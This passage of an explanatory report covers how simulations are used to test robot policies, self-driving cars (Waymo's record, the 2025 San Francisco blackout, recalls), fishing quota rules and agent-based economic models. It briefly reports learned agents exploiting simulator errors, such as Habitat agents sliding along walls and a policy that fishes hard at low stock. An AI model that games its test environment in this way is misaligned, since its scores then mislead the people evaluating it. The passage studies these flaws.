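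Other video models tend to err in the opposite direction. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. *ProWorld* (2026) describes one such error, in which the gripper misses an object but the model shows it lifting the object anyway. This kind of error is more dangerous in a safety test because it hides failures. Developers have reduced it somewhat. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although it measured that error against a physics simulator, not a real robot. The repair in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) made a model more sensitive to altered actions, but using the repaired model to choose between actions did not clearly help robots complete their tasks.

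Reported correlations are often very high. *ProWorld* reached 0.95 over three policies and four tasks, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reached 0.88 with 20 real trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported 0.98 over six policies and 540 trials. In that test, however, the video model replayed movements that the policies had already chosen on real robots. The result shows that the model can predict the results of given movements, but not what would happen if a policy had to react to the model's own images. A developer would also have to run the robot first to get the movements.

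A model's average success rates can also look right when most of the successes it predicts never happened. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) tested seven policies on 15 tasks each, and its model's predicted success rates were off by an average of only 4.8 percentage points. But the published percentages imply that 9 of the 105 real attempts succeeded, and that the model predicted only 3 of these, along with 7 successes that never happened. Its total of 10 was close to the real 9 mostly because its mistakes cancelled out. A model that predicted failure every time would have been off by only 8.6 points.

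The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that reaches new situations or exploits the model's errors. Agents trained in Habitat exploited that simulator in a similar way, by sliding along its walls.

### Correcting a simulation with a few real trials

If a simulator's error is fairly consistent, testers can measure it on a small number of real trials and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some tasks both in simulation and on the robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

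real success rate ≈ simulated rate in the large sample + (real rate − simulated rate on the paired tasks)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The testers also run 50 other tasks in both simulation and reality, and the policy succeeds 41 times in simulation (82%) and 30 times in reality (60%). The simulated success rate was 22 percentage points too high on those tasks, so the estimated real-world success rate for the original runs is 80 − 22 = 58%.

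The 50 real trials alone would have given 60%. The estimate is 2 points lower because those tasks were slightly easier in simulation than the other 1,000, and so probably in reality too. The main benefit is a smaller margin of error, but this depends on how well the simulator predicts which tasks will succeed. The table gives approximate 95% margins for this example.

| Evidence | Estimate | Margin of error |
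|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 60% | ±14 points |
| With simulation, if all 30 real successes also succeeded in simulation | 58% | ±12 points |
| With simulation, if simulated and real outcomes were unrelated | 58% | ±17 points |

In the second row, the simulation improves the estimate as much as about 17 extra real trials would, but in the third row it makes the estimate worse. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would barely change either margin, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 paired tasks.

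Badithela and colleagues found much the same with a real robot arm and 60 paired trials. Their method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the correlation between paired results was 0.72, by more than 20% when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was about −0.05.

The real trials have to be a random sample of all the tasks the robot will do. This is difficult even in a laboratory. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, to represent everything the robot might pick up, and took their extra simulated objects from a separate library. If the robot later works in a kitchen full of wet glasses, the correction may be wrong, and the margin of error will not reflect this.

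The trials also have to be repeatable, so that testers can set up the same task in simulation and in reality. Small differences in starting position can change the result, so Badithela and colleagues averaged each simulated result over 20 nearby starting points. Trials must also be quick to repeat and do little harm, even when they fail. A robot arm that drops a toy can try again a minute later, but nobody can ethically repeat a fatal road accident to correct a driving simulator. Rare injuries are also hard to measure. If a robot injures someone once in 10,000 tasks, 50 real trials will almost certainly include no injuries, and by the rule of three testers could conclude only that the rate is probably below about 6%. Measuring it properly would take tens of thousands of real trials and several injuries.

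## Self-driving cars and the San Francisco power cut of 2025

Developers of self-driving cars can't repeat fatal crashes as experiments, so they simulate dangerous drives on computers. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported in a post about its newest simulator that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver and billions more in simulation (Waymo, 2026). Its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they stopped in the middle of San Francisco's streets when the power failed in December 2025.

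### Ways to simulate a drive

The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive with new software in control. Engineers can test each new version on every difficult situation the fleet has recorded. But the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, like the traders in a backtest. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, and the simulator will log a crash that a real driver would have avoided.

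Developers therefore also build simulated road users that react to the self-driving car. A simulated driver can slow down when the car pulls out, or keep going. The test result depends on how well the developers have modelled human drivers, since a simulated driver that always gives way makes aggressive driving look safe.

Engineers can also invent scenes, or reconstruct real crashes and replace one of the drivers with their software. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a sober driver who never speeds would not start most of the crashes that people do. Reconstructions are also limited to crashes that human drivers have had, so they can't reveal new kinds that software might cause.

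Waymo's 2026 simulator is a *world model*, similar to the video models that roboticists use. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and trained it to produce lidar readings (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or type a request for snow. They can also take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Older methods, which rebuild a scene from recorded images, fail when the new route differs too much from the recorded one.

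The examples in Waymo's post include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. They look realistic, but the post does not include the kind of comparison between a simulator's predictions and real outcomes that roboticists make for robot arms.

The best argument for simulation is that engineers would otherwise have to wait for these events to happen on public roads. A fleet might drive for years before it met a truck facing the wrong way, and then only once, with people nearby. In a simulator, engineers can stage that encounter a thousand times with small variations and repeat the whole set for every software update. Road testing alone can't keep up with the updates, because checking a single version's death rate takes 275 million miles of driving.

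### Looking for rare crashes

Even in a simulator, most miles are uneventful. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to spend less computing time on them. The simulated drivers mostly behave like recorded drivers, but at critical moments a neural network can make one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the network's training data and joined the critical ones together.

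Tests full of dangerous drivers would exaggerate the crash rate, so the method reweights each result. Suppose that in real traffic the driver ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and that the car under test crashes in 1% of those and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million encounters, and a simulator that copied real traffic would need about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the simulated driver brakes hard in half of all encounters instead, 20,000 are enough. The tester then multiplies each crash by the event's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test:

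100 crashes × (0.0001 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 20,000 encounters = 1 per million

This gives the right answer with one five-thousandth of the work. Feng and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times in experiments where a real car drove on test tracks among simulated vehicles.

The weights are only as accurate as the traffic data used to calculate them. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as in the data, the estimate will be ten times too low, however many encounters the tester runs. The method also searches only among the actions of simulated road users, so it would not produce a power cut that switches off a city's traffic lights.

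### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The figures on Waymo's safety data page imply roughly the following numbers of crashes, compared with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
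| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. For human drivers, it uses police records from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of injury crashes in this comparison is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the last row of the table but not in the other two, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

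The average human driver is a fairly low standard, since it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In some of its simulated tests, Waymo compares its software with a sober, attentive driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. Waymo also doesn't adjust its figures for time of day, and it pools data from many versions of the software. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. These complaints are reasonable, but the problems seem too small to account for differences of 82 to 95%.

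The record has two larger gaps. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a comparison, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Its total is now close to the RAND figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a car that has caused no deaths over that distance and has not changed.

It is also hard to know how much of the credit belongs to simulation, because Waymo uses other safety measures too. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company runs trials on closed courses and then phased tests on public roads before it expands to a new city. Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help when a scene is confusing.

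### The power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a failure in PG&E's electricity network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing, after the traffic lights went dark at major junctions.

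Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and on the day of the power cut they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions successfully. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it has interpreted the scene correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the power cut produced "a concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

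As the power cut went on and officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews.

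### One car, one junction, one queue

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how such a backlog can form. Suppose each car in the blacked-out area asks for help once every 50 minutes of driving, and eight remote workers each take a minute to answer a request. Together they can answer eight requests a minute, which is as many as 400 moving cars produce.

| Cars in the area | Cars moving, once the queue settles | Cars stopped | Time from request to answer |
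|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 293 | about 7 | just over 1 minute |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 12 to 13 minutes |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 50 minutes |

Above 400 cars, the workers can't get any more of them moving, so each additional car means one more car standing still.

If a tester simulates one car at one dark junction, the car will stop, ask a worker for help, get an answer within a minute and drive on. Ten thousand repeats will give the same result, because the simulator provides eight idle workers every time. Better graphics would not change this, nor would the method of Feng and colleagues, which looks for driving errors, because the car makes none. Real experience can mislead in the same way, since a small power cut that affects 300 cars gives almost no warning of what will happen with 800.

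The table leaves out the effect of the stopped cars on everyone else, which probably made the real situation worse. Still, simulation could have revealed this problem. A crude model with only a number of cars, a rate of requests and a number of staff is enough to find the threshold. But the tester has to treat the staff as part of the system under test, and most driving simulators model only the car and the road around it.

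Waymo's remedy also makes sense in this model. If the cars request half as many checks, eight workers can keep 800 of them moving. But some of those checks presumably prevented mistakes, so cars that request fewer need testing too. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University. He argued that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. That would be a harder test, because an earthquake could also damage the phone networks that connect the cars to the staff.

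### School buses, traffic cones and floodwater

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo was already dealing with a different failure. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and some Waymo cars were stopping but then driving on too soon. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from holding up buses and emergency vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. Using those predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting behind a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and moved the car on.

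The fault came from combining the old feature, which had not caused this problem before, with the new prediction method, which may well have been better on average. Replaying recordings of stopped school buses could in principle have exposed the fault, because a stopped bus behaves much the same whatever the car does.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September, within days of the version's wide release. The company validated a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. No car had hit anyone, though police had issued 12 citations. But the correction may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction. Waymo responds that it has received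 no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

Errors at freeway roadworks have been harder to fix. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding some other hazard. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

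*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo issued another update, and that three cars drove into a lane coned off for construction three days later. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company can show that it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and that no final repair was ready by the end of November. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

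The seven cars that made the same mistake on 18 May ran copies of one program, so their miles can't count as independent trials. The updates had presumably also passed Waymo's tests, so the tests probably missed some of the ways roadworks vary.

On 20 April 2026, about two months after Waymo published its simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its empty cars encountered deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). On faster roads, the software could slow the car and then drive it into standing water. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, and NHTSA (2026) lists weather limits and map changes as the interim remedy. A simulator that can render a flood lets developers test how the car responds to one, but they still have to choose the right road and speed for the test.

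### The UN rules

Regulators have mostly stopped looking for a single test that could settle such questions. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is for members of a separate agreement, including the United States, which still have to write it into national law.

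Neither text lets a manufacturer rely on simulation alone. The technical regulation requires virtual, track and road tests, a safety management system, and monitoring and reporting after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer presents the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single performance threshold for all vehicles.

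A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence also has to show that its simulator deserves to be believed. The UN's earlier guidelines, known as the New Assessment/Test Method, tell assessors to look at five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulator can represent and what the risks of relying on it are;
- accuracy, meaning how closely it reproduces measured data;
- correctness, meaning whether its code and data are sound;
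- usability, meaning what training and experience its operators need;
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in question.

To check the simulator's accuracy, the manufacturer can run the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and compare results such as stopping distances. A close match on dry asphalt supports the simulator's results for dry asphalt, but the assessor should give it little weight for a flooded road.

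This combination would probably have caught some of Waymo's failures sooner than others. Monitoring revealed the school-bus fault quickly, but only after it had happened on real streets. The queue for remote help is harder to find, because simulations, track tests and road tests usually examine one vehicle at a time, and monitoring during small power cuts would have given reassuring results. An auditor would be most likely to find it, by asking how many cars each remote worker has to serve when every traffic light in the district goes out.

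## Fishing rules tested on simulated seas

Fisheries scientists have used simulations for decades to test *harvest control rules*, which are formulas that turn data about a fish stock into a quota (the total catch allowed over a set period). Several international fisheries now set their quotas with rules chosen this way. Managers can't compare a dozen rules on the same real stock, because each trial would take decades and a bad rule could ruin the fishery.

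### Testing a rule on rival models

The scientists call their method *management strategy evaluation*. It repeats the same loop for every simulated year:

1. An *operating model* stands in for the real stock. Modellers prepare many of these, which differ on matters such as how fast the stock grows but all fit past data reasonably well.
2. A simulated survey estimates the size of the stock, with errors.
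3. The harvest rule turns that estimate into a quota, without access to the stock's true size.
4. Simulated boats catch roughly the quota, and sometimes more.
5. The operating model calculates how many fish are left and how many young ones join them.

After simulating decades of fishing, the modellers score the rule on how large the catch was, how much it varied and how often the stock fell to a dangerous level. They then repeat the test on the other operating models and look for a rule that performs acceptably on nearly all of them.

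The simulated errors can be severe. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* used generic populations of six kinds of fish, including mackerel and rockfish. Its simulated data had bias as well as random noise, and its fleets could differ in how closely they kept to the recommended catch.

Testing on rival models partly protects against structural model error, because nobody has to decide which model is right, but all the models can share the same mistake. *Evaluating the fishery and ecological consequences of the proposed North Sea multi-annual plan* describes a test on 1,000 versions of an ecosystem model with 69 groups of organisms and 10 fishing fleets. The software could not include future changes in temperature, so all 1,000 versions kept conditions as they were in 2013.

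Someone also has to judge how plausible each model is. *Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) lists this among the method's main challenges. Any rule will fail in a sufficiently pessimistic model, so the choice of models largely determines which rules pass.

### A quota that fails when the stock grows slowly

Suppose a fish stock of 700,000 tonnes lives in waters that can support 1 million. Without fishing, a stock of B tonnes grows by r × B × (1 − B/1,000,000) tonnes a year. Scientists are unsure whether r is 0.5 or 0.3. The table shows the stock after 20 years under three ways of fishing.

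| Yearly catch | Fast growth (r = 0.5) | Slow growth (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 100,000 tonnes | 725,000 tonnes | None left |
| 15% of an accurate stock estimate | 700,000 tonnes | 505,000 tonnes |
| 15% of an estimate that is twice too high | 400,000 tonnes | 125,000 tonnes, still falling |

A tester who used only the fast model would approve the fixed quota of 100,000 tonnes a year. The stock grows most when it is at half its maximum size, by 125,000 tonnes a year in the fast model but only 75,000 in the slow one. In the slow model, the quota therefore exceeds growth at any stock size, and in the twentieth year the boats can't find enough fish to fill it.

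The 15% rule works in both models when the estimates are accurate, because the catch shrinks along with the stock. If the survey estimate is twice the true stock, the boats take 30% of the fish, which a slow-growing stock can't replace. Boats that took double their quota would do the same damage. This rule would also have passed a test that left out survey errors and catches over quota.

### Southern bluefin tuna

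The southern bluefin tuna fishery is one of the longest-running real examples. Catches peaked at 81,000 tonnes in 1961 and had fallen to 9,459 tonnes by 2011, according to the blog World Tuna Day (2026). That year, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted a harvest rule known as the Bali Procedure. According to the procedure's specification, the idea arose from a breakdown in the CCSBT's decision-making.

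The operating models differed on how many tuna die naturally, how well the stock reproduces when few adults remain, and how closely fishing boats' catch rates follow the number of fish. The commission wanted a 70% chance that the spawning stock would recover to 20% of its unfished size by 2035, and scientists adjusted the rule until it met this target across the models. The rule combined longline catch rates, as a measure of older fish, with counts of young fish from an aerial survey. It set quotas for three years at a time and limited each change to 3,000 tonnes, so that fishing companies could plan.

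In 2017 the aerial survey ended, and the rule lost one of its two sources of data. The commission replaced the rule in 2019 with the Cape Town Procedure, which estimates the number of young fish from genetic tagging. Scientists take tissue samples from young tuna, release them, and later check how many fish in the catch have matching DNA. The new rule also uses catch rates and genetic evidence of family relationships, which helps estimate the number of adults. It aims for a 50% chance that the stock will reach 30% of its unfished size by 2035.

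When the commission adopted the first rule, the stock was at roughly 5% of its unfished size. By the 2023 assessment, it had grown to about 23%. Catches have risen to 17,300 tonnes, about a fifth of the 1961 peak.

This is a good result and rare real-world evidence, but there is no second population of southern bluefin to show what would have happened under another rule. Lower quotas might have worked almost as well no matter who set them. The assessment also uses much the same family of models as the original tests, so it is not a fully independent check, although the genetic data make it more convincing.

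### When the stock leaves the tested range

Rochet and Rice (2009), in *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation*, asked in their subtitle whether the method was "ignorance disguised as mathematics". They worried that its estimates of risk depend on probability distributions that modellers have to assume. Butterworth, Bentley and colleagues (2010), in *Purported flaws in management strategy evaluation*, replied that the usual alternative, in which experts adjust the advice every year, risks following noise in the data. They wanted people to use their judgement in periodic reviews of the rule instead. Rochet and Rice answered that the method is valuable "when appropriately implemented", so the two sides disagreed much less than the subtitle suggested.

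The southern bluefin tuna commission (CCSBT) gives human judgement a limited role through its *exceptional circumstances* clause. Every year, scientists compare new data with the conditions under which they tested the rule, as CCSBT's *Meta-rules* (2020) explains. If they find a substantial departure, they consider how serious it is and whether to recommend a different quota. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* reserves the clause for cases where following the rule would be "highly risky or highly inappropriate", and forbids using it for small adjustments.

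The metarules also set out a process for recognising exceptional circumstances, because it is hard to be sure of listing every one. In 2017 CCSBT's *Meta-rules and exceptional circumstances considerations* examined three possible cases: a change in the stock's productivity, a change in the fish that Indonesian boats were catching, and total catches above the quota. The Bali Procedure nevertheless stayed in use for quotas up to 2020.

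A review like this can detect only problems that appear in the data. In the example above, a survey that always estimates the stock at twice its true size could look normal for years.

Members can also disagree about whether circumstances are exceptional. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a rule for Atlantic bluefin in 2022. Under the version in ICCAT (2023), the commission must follow the rule unless its scientists identify exceptional circumstances. In 2025 the scientists could not agree on whether there were any (ICCAT, 2025), so the rule still applied. It gave a quota of 2,568 tonnes for the western Atlantic.

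ICCAT's protocol does not treat total catches of up to 120% of the rule's figure as exceptional. According to the EU, the commission set the western quota at that upper limit, which would be about 3,080 tonnes, in effect turning the tolerance into extra quota. The EU argued that any catch above that limit would automatically trigger the protocol, and objected that the United States might leave recreational catches out of its share. In February 2026, ICCAT's *Recreational Catches of Western Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (2026) relayed the American delegation's interpretation of the agreement.

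### Northern cod

Canada managed its northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, without a rule of this kind. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put tens of thousands of people out of work.

The first mistakes were in the data and the models. Canada's policy was to take about a fifth of the fishable cod each year. To estimate how many there were, scientists relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high while the stock shrank because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups and the crews were good at finding them. Research surveys indicated fewer cod, but their results varied a lot from year to year. Through much of the 1980s the estimates were far too high, so boats that kept to their quotas were still taking much more than a fifth. Inshore fishers had complained of shrinking catches for years.

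By 1989 the scientists had recognised much of the error. Under the government's own policy, their new estimate implied a 1989 quota of about 125,000 tonnes. Ministers feared that this would hurt fishing towns, so they set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. A better stock model would not have prevented that political choice.

The two kinds of mistake made each other worse, because years of inflated estimates had left towns and companies dependent on catches the stock could not support. Unusually cold water and foreign fishing just outside Canada's 200-mile limit may also have contributed, and scientists still disagree about how much the cold mattered.

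Simulation could have exposed the first mistake if somebody had included a model in which catch rates stay high while the stock falls. The southern bluefin models allow for this. A tested rule helps against the second mistake mainly because governments agree to it before they know whose quota it will cut. They can still depart from it, as the western Atlantic quota shows.

The cod did not die out, but Canada lifted the moratorium only in 2024.

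### How common chaos is in ecosystems

Harvest tests usually assume that a stock left alone would settle around some natural level, but in a chaotic ecosystem it would keep fluctuating.

The best-known experimental evidence comes from a 74-centimetre-high plastic tank of Baltic Sea water. Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, analysed 2,319 days of records from the tank. Its food web included bacteria, several kinds of plankton and small crustaceans, which researchers counted twice a week. Although the researchers kept light and temperature nearly constant, the organisms' numbers rose and fell by factors of hundreds or more.

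Benincà and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these changes. Its forecasts explained 70 to 90% of the variation for most species a few days ahead, but were much worse at 15 to 30 days. The researchers also estimated the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. A positive value indicates chaos. One method gave about 0.057 a day, so a small difference doubles every 12 days. That method can also give a positive value for random noise, so they used a second one designed to separate noise from chaos, and got 0.04.

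This is strong evidence about one tank. The tank contained no fish, and nobody ran an identical one beside it. Benincà and colleagues suggest that other food webs may also become unpredictable after 5 to 15 generations. That is weeks for plankton, but it would be decades for a fish that takes several years to mature.

In 2022 ecologists from the US fisheries service and the University of California, Santa Cruz, looked for chaos in 172 records of wild populations, each with 30 to 197 observations. They first tested six detection methods on simulated populations, where they knew which series were chaotic, and discarded three methods that were wrong more than half the time on either chaotic or non-chaotic series. The most reliable of the other three missed 29% of the chaotic series and wrongly classified 4% of the non-chaotic series as chaotic.

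That method classified 34% of the wild populations as chaotic. The share was about 80% for plankton, 43% for insects, 29% for bony fish and 16% for mammals. When the ecologists restricted the method to models in which a population's next size depends only on its current size, the overall share fell to about 10%. Earlier researchers probably concluded that chaos was rare because they used such simple models.

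The figure for fish is weak because it is based on 17 records, 15 of them from one place. The error rates also come from simulated populations and may differ for real ones. Still, chaos seems common enough that a tester should include it in some of the operating models.

Chaos does less damage to a harvest rule than to a long forecast, because the rule gets new data every year or every few years. Overall patterns may also be steadier than single species. *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species in a strongly interacting model community* (Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte, 2024) describes a simulated community in which species kept swapping between rare and common while the overall mix stayed the same. A target such as 20% of the unfished stock is harder to define, because a chaotic stock has no single unfished size.

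### Harvest rules learned by trial and error

In management strategy evaluation, people usually propose a few rules and use a simulation to rank them. With *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions in the simulation and gradually favours those that earn more reward, so it can find rules nobody proposed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) begins with a simulated fishery for which mathematicians already knew the best policy. Over 100 runs, the learned policy earned about as much as the best one and left slightly more fish in the water.

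Their second simulation was an ecosystem drifting towards a *tipping point*, beyond which it would suddenly collapse and be hard to restore. They compared the learned policy with a fixed yearly effort just large enough to cancel the drift. Under the fixed effort, random shocks eventually pushed most runs past the tipping point. The learned policy put in a lot of effort at the start to keep the ecosystem further from that point, and usually restored the runs that crossed it anyway. In 3 of the 100 runs, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the policy stopped intervening.

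Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also applied their fishing policy to records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell sharply. The policy would have set lower quotas every year and eventually closed the fishery. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. In a backtest like this one, the recorded stock keeps falling however low the policy sets the quota.

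Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty darn good control*, simulated a predator and two competing prey species. They compared learned policies with two standard rules, taking a fixed share of the stock and taking everything above a fixed level. When boats caught only one species, all the policies did about equally well. When boats caught both prey species, the learned policies achieved higher reward and caused fewer near-extinctions, because they cut fishing when the predator became scarce. But the simulated manager knew the exact size of every population, and the boats fished exactly as instructed.

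In a simpler version with one species, the learned policy sometimes fished hard when the stock was very low. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suspect that the program learned this early in training, when the stock often crashed and catching the remaining fish before a crash earned the most reward. Crashes later became so rare that the program had little chance to unlearn this. The flaw would barely affect an average score, since it matters only when the stock is already very low.

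Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues later used more realistic data in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings* (2024). They simulated walleye, a freshwater fish popular with anglers in Alberta, with survey errors of about 10%. Walleye occasionally produce an enormous generation of young, which happened about once every 40 years in the model. The table shows average scores over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each.

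| Rule | Total catch | Catch of large "trophy" fish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the stock | 237 | 96 |
| Simple rule that fishes less when the stock is low, with optimised settings | 253 | 89 |
| Learned rule using stock size | 250 | 93 |
| Learned rule using stock size and average weight | 249 | 127 |

A neural network did no better than a well-adjusted simple rule when the goal was total catch, but when the goal was trophy fish, the best learned rule scored about 30% higher. It stopped fishing after a big generation appeared, waited about a decade for those fish to grow, and then caught up to three-quarters of the fishable stock in a year. Some of its advantage may come from having information about fish weight, which the simple rules lacked. A simple rule to wait until the average fish is heavy might do nearly as well.

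These programs each controlled a whole fishery, but *Kant-Q* (2026) tested several learners that shared one simulated lake. The lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the learners left each month doubled, up to that limit. Five agents could therefore take 10 tonnes each every month forever. Five ordinary learning programs, each rewarded for its own catch, tried to take about 48 tonnes each and emptied the lake in the first month. Agents using a method that looks for the best catch if everyone chooses the same amount kept the lake full for the whole year and caught six times as much. When each agent learned separately, however, the fish lasted only about five months on average, even with this method. A rule that passes a test with one manager may therefore fail when several countries' programs compete for the same stock.

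All of these results come from simulations, and the hake comparison is the closest to a field test. Alberta would be a reasonable place to run one, because it manages about 30 walleye lakes with special harvest licences and could use the learned rule on some of them. If the model is right about how often big generations appear, every four years about three of the 30 lakes would have one. The trial would then need another decade or so before those fish were large enough to catch.

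## Agent-based models of economies and epidemics

Agent-based models simulate individuals and add up the results, whereas most simulated fisheries track a few totals, such as tonnes of tuna. Economists have simulated whole countries this way, and in March 2020 the British government relied partly on an agent-based model, CovidSim, in deciding how to respond to the coronavirus. A developer could put an AI agent that grants loans or buys supplies into a simulated economy to see how it affects everyone else before it deals with real firms.

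### How a simulated economy runs

In a simple model, each quarter might go like this:

1. Every firm predicts its sales, sets a price and decides how much to produce.
2. It orders materials and hires or dismisses workers.
3. Firms that are short of cash ask a bank for a loan, and the bank accepts or refuses.
4. Workers receive wages, pay tax and spend part of the rest at firms they choose partly at random.
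5. Firms that can't pay their debts close, and new ones may open.

The program then adds up everyone's output to get GDP, and the next quarter starts from there. It has no rule for recessions, but one can follow from rules that are each about one person or one business. If a large firm closes, for example, its suppliers lose sales, its workers spend less and its bank has less to lend. The random choices make every run different, so modellers repeat the simulation many times and look at the range of results.

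*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces agent-based models of economies to Barbara Bergmann, whose 1974 model had workers, firms, a bank, a government and a central bank, and fitted American statistics from 1967 to 1970. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reports that once the output looks realistic, modellers usually change a tax rate or a lending rule and see what difference it makes. People disagree about how much realism these experiments require.

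### A ladder of evidence

Modellers can offer four kinds of evidence, which form a rough ladder.

| Evidence | What the modeller shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible rules | Individuals behave as experiments or surveys suggest | Whether the rules give the right results together |
| Known patterns | The model reproduces general facts, such as a few huge firms among many small ones | Whether quite different rules would do the same |
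| Estimated settings | Some choice of settings brings the output close to real data | Whether those settings still hold when conditions change |
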